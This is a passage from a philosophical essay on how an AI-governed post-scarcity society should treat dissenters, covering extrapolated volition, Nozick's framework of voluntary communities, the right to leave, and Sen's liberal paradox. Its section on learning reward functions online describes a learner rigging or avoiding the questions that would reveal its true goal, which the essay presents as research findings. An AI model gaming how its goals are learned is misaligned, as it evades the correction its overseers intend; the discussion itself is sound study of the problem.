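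Yudkowsky extends this from one fact to a whole outlook. Our extrapolated volition is what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. He meant it as the starting instruction for a superintelligent AI that would act for all of humanity, but only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In a later summary, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly.

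Three measures describe how far we should trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the person contradicts themselves, such as by complaining whether or not they get a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as he looked in the box, so the distance is short. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

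Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to block something than to bring it about. If our far-extrapolated selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason not to destroy what we have. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might also outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. This protects minorities better than a simple vote would, though Mercen may be a minority of one. Yudkowsky soon moved these rules out of the core of the proposal and treated them as features of a good place to live, which people might or might not choose.

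Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, objects that a person can approve of each step in a series and still end up far from where they began. He imagines a succession of selves, the first of whom wants to be more altruistic. Later selves extend their concern equally to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, then to everything worthwhile. One reader protested that nobody should run the universe for the benefit of rocks.

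The same could happen to Mercen. Wanting to be fair to the Authority, he decides to judge rulers partly by their results. The results are excellent, and after some years he concludes that accountability mattered only because it used to produce good results. A few years later he is living in a middle heaven and finds his old objection quaint. Each version of him approves of the next, but the man in the empty classroom would be appalled by the last, so approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the whole change.

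Yudkowsky replied that he would show an AI the series as an example of how extrapolation should not work, and then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. This request is hard to meet. In Mercen's series, the suspicious step is the one where accountability stops being an end and becomes a means. But we can't forbid every such step, because people do sometimes discover that they have mistaken a means for an end. For example, a miser might learn that he only ever wanted money for security.

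Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, defended long extrapolations by imagining an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to grant black people rights because women would be next. The man is right about where the argument leads but wrong to reject it for that reason. Gloor concluded that the man's original self should have no vote on his final self's values until he has gone through the arguments himself. This is a strong reply, and it shows that if people could veto any future self they disliked, a committed racist would stay racist forever.

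It does assume that the steps are sound arguments, and Mercen's may not be. Nothing refuted his belief in accountability, and living comfortably without accountability may have worn the belief away. The order of events could matter too. Another reader pointed out that nobody can take in everything, so whoever runs the extrapolation has to choose what the person hears and when, and a hundred heartwarming stories might lead them to different values than a hundred statistics would. Armstrong suggested that if trillions of different starting points lead to only a thousand endpoints, the process is probably determining the outcome more than the original values are. A critic answered that there may just be few good endpoints. Running several quite different procedures would help, since an answer they all reached would be harder to attribute to any one of them.

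A society might let Mercen's extrapolated self overrule his actual one. The case for this is strongest when the extrapolation is short, as with Fred and the diamond, but then there is little need for it, because we can open the box and let Fred choose. Yudkowsky held that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. Mercen has heard the argument. If a simulation predicts that a wiser Mercen would accept the Authority, the society can tell him so and show him the reasoning. If he remains unconvinced, the society may still trust the prediction, but it can't claim that he agrees.

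Yudkowsky thought that very powerful helpers need different precautions. If Fred angrily orders a genie to grant a wish that will kill him, a genie that warns him once and then obeys has done something close to murder. I think this is a better argument for refusing to help than for imposing a life on someone, because a genie that refuses leaves Fred roughly where he was. But the distinction is harder to draw in Wales's story, where hardly anything can happen without the Authority's help, so its refusal can amount to a ban.

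### When asking changes the answer

A learner may also influence the values it is trying to learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that must find out its goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child finds out whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it is worth 10 if the child's goal is to be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Whether the child can influence its goal by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would answer.

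| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each independently gives either answer with equal chance | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother certainly says banker, the father certainly says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

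Learning is uninfluenceable if the probability that each goal is the right one depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions can't change. The learner's experience then only helps it discover which world it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a goal, h is the learner's history, and μ ranges over the possible worlds. Learning is unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the average goal it expects to end up with, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row of the table shows a process that is unriggable and can still be influenced.

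In the last row, the child asks the mother and gets 10. Suppose that asking her takes 1 point off the child's score whichever career is right. Asking the father would then be better for a future banker, by 10 to 9, and for a future doctor, by 1 to 0. The child still asks the mother, because it then gets a banker's goal and scores 9, whereas asking the father would give it a doctor's goal and a score of 1. A learner that can rig its goal will sometimes choose an action that scores worse on every goal it might have, because that action gives it an easier goal.

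It may also avoid asking at all. In one experiment, Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple program on a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The program had learned that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until it asked, its rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. So it went straight to the money and received 4.9 points under those rules, half of 10 minus a small penalty for moving. Under the correct goal, it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

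Officials could behave the same way without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a department has to satisfy Mercen and expects him to demand a veto over the Authority, which would be very hard to grant. The department would look more successful on paper if it listed him as undecided and sent him a larger apartment. If it had to ask him what he wanted, it would look more successful if it asked on one of his lonely evenings. Petersen calls adjusting one's goals to fit how things are "thinkful wishing", and gives the fox's sour grapes as an example. Here the department would be deciding on Mercen's behalf that he never wanted the veto.

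One remedy is to aim at what the person would have said without the learner's interference. If we tell a machine to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if we told it instead to pursue the goal that person would have written had we never switched it on. For Mercen, this would mean honouring what he would have said if no avatar had ever spoken to him.

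But that would also protect Mercen's mistakes. Early on, for example, he believed that the Authority would assign people to heavens, until an avatar corrected him. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and any honest conversation with a living dissenter is such a process. A society can still reduce the temptation to rig it by recording Mercen's objection in his own words before replying, having someone who gains nothing from his answer ask the questions, and letting him correct the record. How explaining something to him differs from manipulating him is a separate question.

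### Reading a mind

When behaviour is ambiguous and questions can change the answer, looking at the brain could help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds excellent cards and bets against Bob, who is playing as if his are better. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and expect him to because he looks so confident. Her bet is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know which goal she had.

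We would have to know what the parts of her brain represent, and a scan alone doesn't show that. Even knowing this might not be enough in Ivo's case. If a scan showed that he felt fear whenever he thought of the avatar, the fear might be distorting his judgement, or it might be how he recognises a threat to something he values. To choose between these explanations, we would need a view about when fear is reasonable, which is the kind of normative assumption the scan was supposed to make unnecessary.

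Reading a mind without consent would be wrong even if it worked well. In the evenings Mercen longs for a comfortable heaven. He doesn't endorse that longing, but it might show up more strongly than his objection to the Authority, and anyone who saw it would know how to manipulate him. People also need to try out thoughts that they may reject. If Mercen knew that the Authority was following his doubts as he had them, he might stop letting himself doubt, and the reading would then change the values it was meant to discover. He also objects that nobody can check the Authority's power, and reading his mind by force to understand that objection would give him more reason to hold it.

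Yudkowsky allows his procedure to use a complete readout of a person's brain. In one example, the readout shows that Fred, who says he must kill Steve to protect others, really just hates Steve and would be horrified by this if the hatred faded. It would be circular to defend the reading by saying that Fred would consent if he were wiser, because the procedure needs the readout to learn what a wiser Fred would consent to. Asking Fred first avoids this problem. Yudkowsky does consider that people might turn out not to want a machine to predict them, and says that the attempt should then fail harmlessly, but by then the machine has already made the prediction.

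Wales's Authority asks before reading anyone's brain, but an avatar can still tell a good deal from Mercen's face and pulse, which is why she offers him control over them. A ban on reading brains protects very little against a skilled enough observer. The society can't expect people to ignore a frown, but it could forbid its agents to collect such signs systematically or to use them for purposes the person hasn't agreed to.

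Consent to a reading means little unless the person knows what the reader will look for and why, and can stop it partway. Refusing must also carry no penalty, including suspicion, because drawing conclusions from a refusal is itself a way of reading the person's mind. Suspicion becomes harder to avoid as more people agree to be read, since the few who decline begin to look as if they have something to hide.

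If Ivo declines, the society has to act without knowing why he kept his limp, which it can often do. For example, it could make sure human surgeons are available and tell him once where to find them. This hardly burdens him if he is keeping to a principle, and if he is only afraid of avatars, it lets him have his leg mended whenever he likes.

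## Separate communities and the right to leave

A society can let people live differently even if it can't tell why they reject it. A man who moves to a village without machines doesn't have to explain whether he loves manual work or distrusts machines. Letting dissenters live separately is the most popular answer to dissent among people who write about futures of plenty. After reviewing writings by AI alignment researchers, effective altruists (who try to do as much good as possible on the evidence) and related groups, Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, calls it arguably the nearest thing they have to a consensus, though the review did not include a poll.

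The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its classic form in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a "minimal state", which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. In the last part, Nozick argues that such a state could also be inspiring, and tries to do so without relying on the theory of rights in the earlier chapters.

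### Nozick's possible worlds

Nozick asks what the best possible world would be for everyone in it. In his thought experiment, you create a world by imagining it, with whatever inhabitants you like. They may stay or leave for worlds they imagine themselves, and the people they imagine may do the same. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its rational inhabitants may leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and believe would last.

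The condition that a preferred world must last excludes idle fantasies. I might prefer a world in which everyone waits on me, but its inhabitants would leave at once, so my preference doesn't make my present world unstable.

If you made yourself an absolute monarch and exploited your subjects, they could imagine the same world without you and would all go there. For the same reason, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. Economists use a similar condition to define the "core" of a game, the set of divisions of goods that no group could improve on for all its members by breaking away.

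Nozick then argues that members of a stable association receive what they contribute. Deciding whether to stay in a world with me is the same as deciding whether to admit me to it. The others will admit me only if

U(admitting me) ≥ U(excluding me),

where U measures how good they find each outcome, including what they have to give me. This sets a ceiling on my share, and competition pushes my share up to it. Say I am a doctor whose work is worth 10 to any village. If one village offers me 6, another can offer 7 and still gain 3, and a third can offer 8. The villages can't agree to hold my pay down, because I can always imagine one that hasn't joined the agreement. The offers therefore rise towards 10, which is my "marginal contribution", the difference my presence makes to the others.

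The members of a world may instead share by some other rule, such as equal division, but they must all agree on it, since anyone who preferred a different rule would leave. Nozick also forbids imagining people who are bound to want your world above all others, or knowingly giving them a past that would make them want it. Otherwise you could fill your world with contented slaves who would never leave.

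Nozick calls his argument intuitive and doesn't prove that stable associations exist. He describes a case in which none would exist. If a community of n people produces n² units of well-being and shares them equally, each member gets n. People in a community of 100 would then do better in a community of 101, so everyone would keep moving to larger ones.

### When only company is worth anything

In a post-scarcity society, no village needs the doctor's work, because every village can have perfect medicine just by asking. Nozick doesn't discuss this case, but his reasoning still applies to whatever people want from each other, which will mostly be company, including conversation, affection and attention. A village will admit me if its members want me around, and people whom everyone wants around will be able to choose any village.

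This is hard on people whose company few others enjoy. Today a bad-tempered plumber has a place in his village because the pipes need mending. The neighbours put up with his manner, and some grow fond of him. In a post-scarcity village nobody needs a plumber, and under Nozick's argument he is guaranteed only what his presence is worth to the others, which may be nothing. He might become better company once he was rested and had no bills to pay, but the argument doesn't guarantee that.

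Nozick is more hopeful because he distinguishes between what a person gets from an association and what they take from it, which he measures by what the others give up. I may gain a great deal from ordinary social life while my neighbours give up almost nothing. He therefore expects people to prefer living among equals with different talents to being the one star in a crowd of admirers. This is plausible for casual company, such as people find in a village square. Friendship and teaching are different because a friend or teacher who spends an hour with me can't spend it with someone else.

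Free goods also make the n² case more important. A population of n contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so if people mainly want the chance to meet one another, the value of a place grows roughly with the square of its population. Everyone who leaves a town for a popular heaven makes the town slightly worse and the heaven slightly better, which gives the next person more reason to go. This wouldn't empty every town, because many people like small places, but a town could lose nearly everyone even though most of them had liked it best at its old size.

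### From the model to a real society

Nozick proposes a "framework", a society of many communities that people may join if admitted, leave if they wish, and try to change. A community may ban books, share all its property or regulate sex. It doesn't have to let members stay if they opt out of a rule, because a commune where some people kept their earnings would no longer be the one the others had joined. A central authority stops communities from attacking each other and enforces the right to leave.

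He defends the framework by pointing out how much people differ, asking whether any one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Yogi Berra. Even if one kind of society were best for all of them, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He would rather have people try many communities and abandon the ones they dislike, a method he calls a "filter device". Its great advantage for a society with dissenters is that no official has to infer what they value. But other people can misread leaving and staying, as they can any behaviour, because someone may leave a good community out of boredom or stay in a bad one out of fear.

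Nozick admits that the framework falls short of his model in several ways. People can't create the neighbours they want. Communities interfere with each other. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and resources, and some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. A powerful post-scarcity society could remove many of these problems. In Wales's story, travel takes no time, and anyone can ask an avatar what another heaven is like. But even the Authority can't supply willing neighbours. If it created people who wanted above all to attend Mercen's lectures, it would break Nozick's rule against contented slaves. 'Spians have no feelings, so creating them doesn't break the rule, but that is also why Mercen doesn't want their company.

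In *The framework for utopia*, Bader objects that people may stay in a community they don't think is best. Moving may cost too much, they may wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or each may be waiting for the others to go first. Worse, if the only test is whether anyone now wants to leave, a community can pass it by killing or brainwashing its unhappy members. Nozick's theory of rights forbids both, but he meant this argument to work without that theory, and on its own it doesn't rule them out. As with the dean's philosophers, people's wish to stay counts in a community's favour only if manipulation didn't produce it.

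Nozick notices that "don't join" is a better answer to a critic than "leave". Someone who has spent thirty years in a community has friends there and has helped to build it. If they leave because its rules change, they lose much of this. He suggests that people who join should sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the community changes, which could cover the cost of leaving. That would have been a reasonable remedy in 1974, but in a post-scarcity society the person who leaves already has everything that compensation could buy, and it can't replace the friends they have lost.

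### Kukathas and Okin

Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), compares a free society to a group of islands, with many overlapping authorities and none above the rest. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the view of most liberal writers at the time, who wanted to give minorities special rights to protect their cultures but also to make them respect the liberal rights of their own members. Kukathas rejects both demands. In his view, groups get no special rights, but they may run themselves illiberally, and members who object may leave.

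Kukathas argues from freedom of conscience. If a sect believes God has appointed its elders, its members can't live by that belief once the state makes them hold elections. A state with the power to correct every sect may itself be mistaken. He accepts that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but denies that this makes them any less free to leave.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin had already replied to earlier versions of this argument in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). Women often have the least say in a group's rules and so most need a way out, but their upbringing may leave them least able to use it. Take Dina, whose parents sent only her brothers to school. She married at sixteen, speaks no language that outsiders understand, and has learned since infancy that women who leave are wicked. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but the right to leave does her very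 little good. She may also love her religion and object only to how its men treat her, in which case leaving would mean giving up everything she loves because of one complaint.

A defender of Kukathas could say that Dina may really value her life, and that outsiders who broke up her community to free her might harm her more than her husband does. This is a good argument against raiding the village but a poor one against teaching her to read. A group that keeps its girls ignorant protects its elders' consciences but harms the girls, because they never get to form a conviction they could have rejected. Baccarini and Perhat (2021) share Kukathas's aim of strongly protecting conscience, but conclude in *Living According to Conscience* that his theory fails to do so adequately.

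### What leaving takes

For Dina to have a real right of exit, she would need knowledge, means, somewhere to go and a way back.

A woman raised in a separate community needs to know that other places exist and what living there is like, and she has to be able to check this with someone other than her elders. An avatar could visit and tell her in an afternoon. Her elders would object that the visit undermines their way of life, and they may be right, but people can't use a right to leave if they don't know they have it.

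In the past, having the means to leave a community has mostly meant having money. The Hutterites, a Christian group, hold all property in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members whom a Manitoba colony had expelled for joining another church could not claim any share of its assets. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) discusses the financial and emotional distress that vulnerable members of minority groups may suffer if they leave. A post-scarcity society could end the financial distress by having a house ready for anyone who left. It can't end the emotional distress of a woman whose mother will never speak to her again, but it can at least make sure that she doesn't lose her children by leaving.

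Abundance also weakens one of the usual reasons for stopping people from leaving. Nozick worries about a member whom the community has educated in return for a promise to use those skills at home. Bader points out that Nozick's theory of contracts would allow the community to enforce the promise, while his argument about utopia requires letting the person go. When anyone who asks can have a doctor, a village loses little by releasing the one it trained, but abundance doesn't so easily end a parent's duties to a small child.

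A right to leave one community doesn't include a right to enter another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude as separate rights. If every group excludes the same person, that person may be free to leave but have nowhere to go. *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines an association of white residents who ostracise a family, and then ostracise any white person who refuses to take part. Each resident is only choosing their own company, but together they create something like apartheid. Free food wouldn't stop them, and shunning might hurt even more in a post-scarcity society, because company is one of the few things the victim can't get by asking. At least one inhabited place must therefore accept anyone who comes, and people must be free to found new places.

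A way back matters because people can't learn much about a life from a description. Without a way back, nobody could take Elster's test of moving to the city and returning, and cautious people would refuse to try a life they might have loved. Some communities have a fair objection, since a monastery would hardly be a monastery if its monks came and went as they pleased. It could hold a monk's place for a year and then decide whether to readmit him, as long as the wider society always took people back.

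### Children

Adults who knowingly join a strict community have accepted its rules, but their children haven't. Nozick says somebody must make sure children learn about the range of alternatives. He recognises that parents may think it vital to keep their children from hearing about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, but he doesn't resolve this conflict.

One way to avoid it is to have no children. In the comments on *everything is okay*, a utopian story posted online, its author says the utopia they have in mind allows copies of existing people but no children, because the rules for children are too hard to work out. When asked, the author agrees that this would stop people who badly want families from having them, if none of the substitutes satisfied them. A ban on children would also doom every community that hopes to last by raising its own members.

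Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from the faith. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had not found out what most of the children wanted, noting that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Asking them would have helped, but a fourteen-year-old who has met only Amish people knows little about other ways to live.

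Although no upbringing is neutral, a society can require parents to raise their children in a way that makes it possible for them to leave the community later. Children should learn to read and to speak a language that outsiders understand. They should know some adults from outside the community and be able to talk to them alone. When they grow up, they should be able to live somewhere else for a while and come back.

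Even this would change some communities so much that they died out. In Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal argues that closing a community's borders protects its culture but also traps its members and cuts them off from alternatives they could learn from. If a way of life ends because its grown children have seen the alternatives and prefer them, something valuable may be lost, but the children were entitled to choose. The majority should accept the same rule, so children who grow up in the heavens should be able to spend a year on Old Earth and hear from Mercen why he stayed.

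### From villages to galaxies

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, extends the idea of separate communities to the whole universe. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children or being admired by friends, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. A modest amount of matter near Earth is enough to satisfy mundane values, while pursuing exotic ones could use every galaxy. Life on Earth would therefore stay much as it is, without its worst cruelties. Successive regions outward would have longer lives, then post-scarcity, then machine bodies and simulated worlds. In the farthest region, matter would be arranged for purposes nobody alive now could understand.

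Both sides might agree to this because both could gain from it. Suppose the mundane side values everything near Earth at 100 and everything distant at 1, and the exotic side values them the other way round. If they split both regions equally, each side gets 50.5. If each takes all of the region it values more, each gets 100.

The author gives four premises for expecting this outcome, with a rough probability for each:

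| Premise | Meaning | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that want them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Both kinds of values have similar influence when the division happens | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources by then | 45% |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. The author calls the multiplication naive and could easily be persuaded to change the figures. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

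One commenter objected that some people's utopias rule each other out. If one person thinks wild nature is full of suffering and another thinks living under AI management is torture, dividing up the galaxies won't satisfy both. The author replied that such conflicts are rare, but admitted that some sacred sites raise the same problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. People who want everyone to live the same way pose a similar problem for any system of separate communities.

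The essay also proposes "firewalls" to stop information from travelling inwards, because people might find it hard to care about a school play if they knew what was going on in other galaxies. But a person can't decide to move to a place they have never heard of. The author concedes that the arrangement seems unjust, since people in the inner regions would by most standards have worse lives, and suggests moving them outwards when they die if they would endorse the move on reflection. This replaces their actual answer with a guess. Adults who had been told roughly what they would be missing could fairly choose ignorance for themselves, but not for their grandchildren.

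In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a less detailed goal called "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful even if the teenager has no idea what to do in life. His provisional list of requirements includes abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to reflect on one's values, and a wide range of futures that remain possible. Ramsahoye sees Nozick's framework as part of this idea, because many moral views could flourish in a viatopia. But Nozick wanted the framework to be permanently voluntary, while MacAskill describes a stage on the way to something else.

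A society that took this view of itself would have its own reason to look after its dissenters, since they preserve ways of living that others may want later. But this reason is limited. A village of actors, with good records of how people used to live there, might keep a way of living available to humanity while leaving Mark Perperson without a single real neighbour.

### Linter and Mercen

In Iain Banks's novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a starship from the Culture secretly visits Earth in 1977. The Culture is a vast post-scarcity society governed mostly by machine minds. Dervley Linter, one of the crew, decides to stay on Earth, where people seem to him more alive than people at home. He has the ship remove the improvements the Culture made to his body, and he becomes drawn to Catholicism. His colleague Diziet Sma thinks he is romanticising a cruel place, but she can't change his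 mind. Robbers later stab him to death in New York.

The right to leave serves Linter well. He knows both societies, the ship gives him the means to stay, and Earth is full of real people who are there for reasons of their own. He can go home while the ship is nearby, though he couldn't have counted on that after it left. Nobody has to settle his argument with Sma before letting him go, even though she may be right about Earth. His death doesn't show that he chose badly, since he knew Earth was dangerous.

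The people of Earth don't have the same right, because they have never heard of the Culture. Many are hungry, and none of them chose a hard life over an easy one as Linter did. If the Culture ended their poverty, he would lose much of what he stayed for, but he couldn't fairly ask them to stay poor for his sake. A just post-scarcity society could offer someone like him only places where everyone had knowingly chosen hardship, such as the lowest heavens in Wales's story, though Linter might find them a little artificial.

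Mercen doesn't want to leave. He valued a particular classroom, and it emptied because his students used their right to leave, which everyone in this debate wants to protect. They had knowledge, means, somewhere to go and a way back. Giving Mercen the same four things would not make his students return. A new community elsewhere would help him only if they wanted to join it, and it would not address his objection to the Authority's power.

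Nozick would say that nobody has wronged Mercen. He writes that a person who won't conform has no right to make others cooperate so that he can live as he likes. Bader describes a harder case, in which a community can't survive without one member who would rather live elsewhere. Forcing that member to stay would give everyone else the community they want, so a society that merely added up satisfied preferences might do it. Even that calculation wouldn't support Mercen, because a whole class would have to stay for the sake of one lecturer.

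But some of the students may have left only because the others were leaving. Suppose forty of them would each come back if at least thirty did. None wants to sit in an empty room, so nobody returns, although all forty would be happier if they did. The society could help by keeping a list that takes effect only once thirty people have signed it. If thirty sign, Mercen gets his class back without forcing anyone to attend. If only six sign, he learns that most of them prefer the heavens, and he can ask whether the six would like a seminar.

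## Values about how other people live

Some dissenters would still object even if the society had given them everything they needed to live as they liked. One example is Agnes, a stonemason who believes that people need work that others depend on, and that living off machines degrades them. She has a valley where she and forty others cut stone and grow their own food. The others enjoy the life, but Agnes can't stop thinking about the heavens, where billions of people do no necessary work. A second valley wouldn't help her, because her value concerns how everyone lives.

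### Three kinds of utopian

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian by what they would do about everyone else. An imperialistic utopian would force everyone into their ideal community. A missionary utopian also wants everyone to join, but only if they are persuaded. An existential utopian wants the community to exist and last, so that anyone who likes it can live there. The Thousand Nations blog post *The Framework is Libertarian, But Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009) points out that missionary and existential utopians ought to support Nozick's framework of voluntary communities, while imperialistic utopians have much less reason to.

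If Agnes were an existential utopian, the valley would be enough for her. As a missionary, she would tour the heavens giving talks and be unhappy as long as people stayed there. As an imperialist, she would switch off the machines. The missionary and the imperialist may hold the same belief about how people should live, and hold it equally deeply, so the society can't tell whether Agnes is dangerous from how deeply she holds her value.

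Nozick's framework doesn't ban imperialists. Bader stresses that they may found a community and run it on their own principles, as long as they don't force those principles on outsiders. He explains that the framework should satisfy people's preferences about their own communities, but not about other people's, because everyone's preferences about their own community can in principle be satisfied together. But if Agnes wants machines nowhere and someone else wants them everywhere, at most one of them can succeed. Bader thinks this rules out coercion without any appeal to rights, because a utopia has to be the best world for each person in it.

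Agnes could object that this definition rules out her view from the start. She thinks the best world is one where everybody lives well, and in that world some people may not like their own community. Bader accepts that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one, and that having no framework would satisfy only anarchists. The society therefore can't claim to be neutral, but it can tell Agnes that its framework allows her way of life, while hers would exclude all others.

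### One book and two readers

People's preferences about each other can cause trouble without anyone being an imperialist. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with what everyone prefers.

The theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of the possible outcomes and produce a ranking for society. Sen doesn't ask much of society's ranking, only that it never goes round in a circle, since a circle can leave no outcome that is at least as good as all the others. He then sets three conditions:

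- Unrestricted domain: the rule must work whatever rankings people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must rank it higher too.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, such as whether or not they themselves read a certain book.

No rule meets all three conditions. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, a prude and a lewd reader, who rank the outcomes as follows:

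| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these odd rankings. The prude wants nobody to read the book, but thinks it less dangerous for him to read it than for the lewd reader to. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but would enjoy corrupting the prude more.

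Write N for nobody reading, P for the prude reading, L for the lewd reader reading, and ≻ for "society ranks higher than".

1. N and P differ only in whether the prude reads. He would rather not, so N ≻ P.
2. L and N differ only in whether the lewd reader reads. He would like to, so L ≻ N.
3. Both men prefer P to L, so P ≻ L.

Together, these form the cycle P ≻ L ≻ N ≻ P. Whichever outcome society picks, it overrides either one man's say over his own reading or a preference that both men share.

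In this example the two men's pairs share one outcome, N. If both men had the final say over the same pair, their decisions would contradict each other whenever they disagreed about it. Now suppose the pairs don't overlap, with Tom having the final say between w and x, and Una between y and z. Tom ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and Una ranks them x, y, z, w. Then w ≻ x because of Tom, x ≻ y because both prefer it, y ≻ z because of Una, and z ≻ w because both prefer it. The ranking is again circular, which completes the proof.

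A post-scarcity society could give each man a free copy, but this wouldn't help. The second copy adds a fourth outcome, in which both men read. We can suppose that the lewd reader likes this outcome best and the prude likes it least. Whatever the other does, the prude would rather not read and the lewd reader would rather read. If each does as he likes, only the lewd reader reads, although both would prefer that only the prude did.

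The same could happen with Agnes and Felix, who lives in a heaven, if the choice were about spending a week being served by machines instead of reading the book. Agnes would rather endure that week herself than have Felix enjoy it, and Felix would give up his own week to see her converted. Neither is trying to force anything on the other, but society still can't respect both their liberty and their shared preference.

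### Ignoring preferences about others

One response is to stop counting external preferences. Ronald Dworkin, who introduced the distinction between personal and external preferences, argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting external ones can count some people twice. Suppose 60 people in a town want a theatre and 50 want a swimming pool. Another 20, who never swim, favour the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins 70 to 60, but only because the swimmers benefit from other people's approval as well as their own wishes. Dworkin thought this failed to treat the theatregoers as equals.

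The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower rule in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which excludes antisocial preferences such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. His rule would exclude Randall's wish to see Joyce suffer, but not Agnes's wish to close the heavens, because she sincerely wants the people in them to have better lives. The society would need Dworkin's broader rule to exclude her wish.

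Dworkin's approach breaks Sen's circle by counting only what each man wants for himself. The prude wants not to read the book and the lewd reader wants to read it, so giving it to the lewd reader satisfies both preferences. But both men would still rather the prude had it, so the society would be protecting their liberty by giving them an outcome that both like less than another available one.

A more serious objection is that an abolitionist who has never been a slave has an external preference that slavery should end, and it seems perverse to ignore it. Dworkin's defenders can answer that slavery wrongs the slaves, so we can condemn it without counting the abolitionist's preference. This answer works well when the victims can complain, but less well for the babies in *Brave New World*, who will grow up to like what the nurses did to them. Agnes thinks the people in the heavens resemble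 those babies. If so, the society should consider her evidence even if it doesn't count her preference. It should check whether people in the heavens know about other ways of living, can think critically about their own, and are able to leave. If all three are true, Agnes still dislikes how they live, but she has not shown that anyone has wronged them.

Agnes's own suffering is harder to set aside. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) formally distinguishes Mill's principle from unanimity. Unanimity lets an outsider block a change merely by preferring things as they were, whereas Mill's principle lets a group make a change its members want if it doesn't reduce any outsider's welfare. The two principles give different results only when an outsider's preferences don't match her welfare. If Agnes can't sleep for thinking about billions of idle people, her welfare has fallen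 by any ordinary measure, and Mill's principle would seem to protect her from the heavens.

Two of Sen's critics similarly argued that there is no general presumption in favour of freedom when one person's choices affect another's welfare. In a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) called their version of liberalism an "empty box" because it would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. A society that wants to protect more freedom than that has to let some people go on suffering over how others live. It can acknowledge Agnes's suffering and offer her comfort, but it can't let her distress give her control over Felix's life.

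### Waiving rights and trading morals

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed another solution in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). It counts external preferences but lets people waive a right when using it would backfire. The prude is entitled not to read the book. But if he leaves it alone, the lewd reader is entitled to pick it up, which is what the prude likes least. The prude does better by waiving his right and reading the book himself. This removes N ≻ P from the circle and leaves P ≻ L ≻ N, so the prude reads the book, which both men prefer to L.

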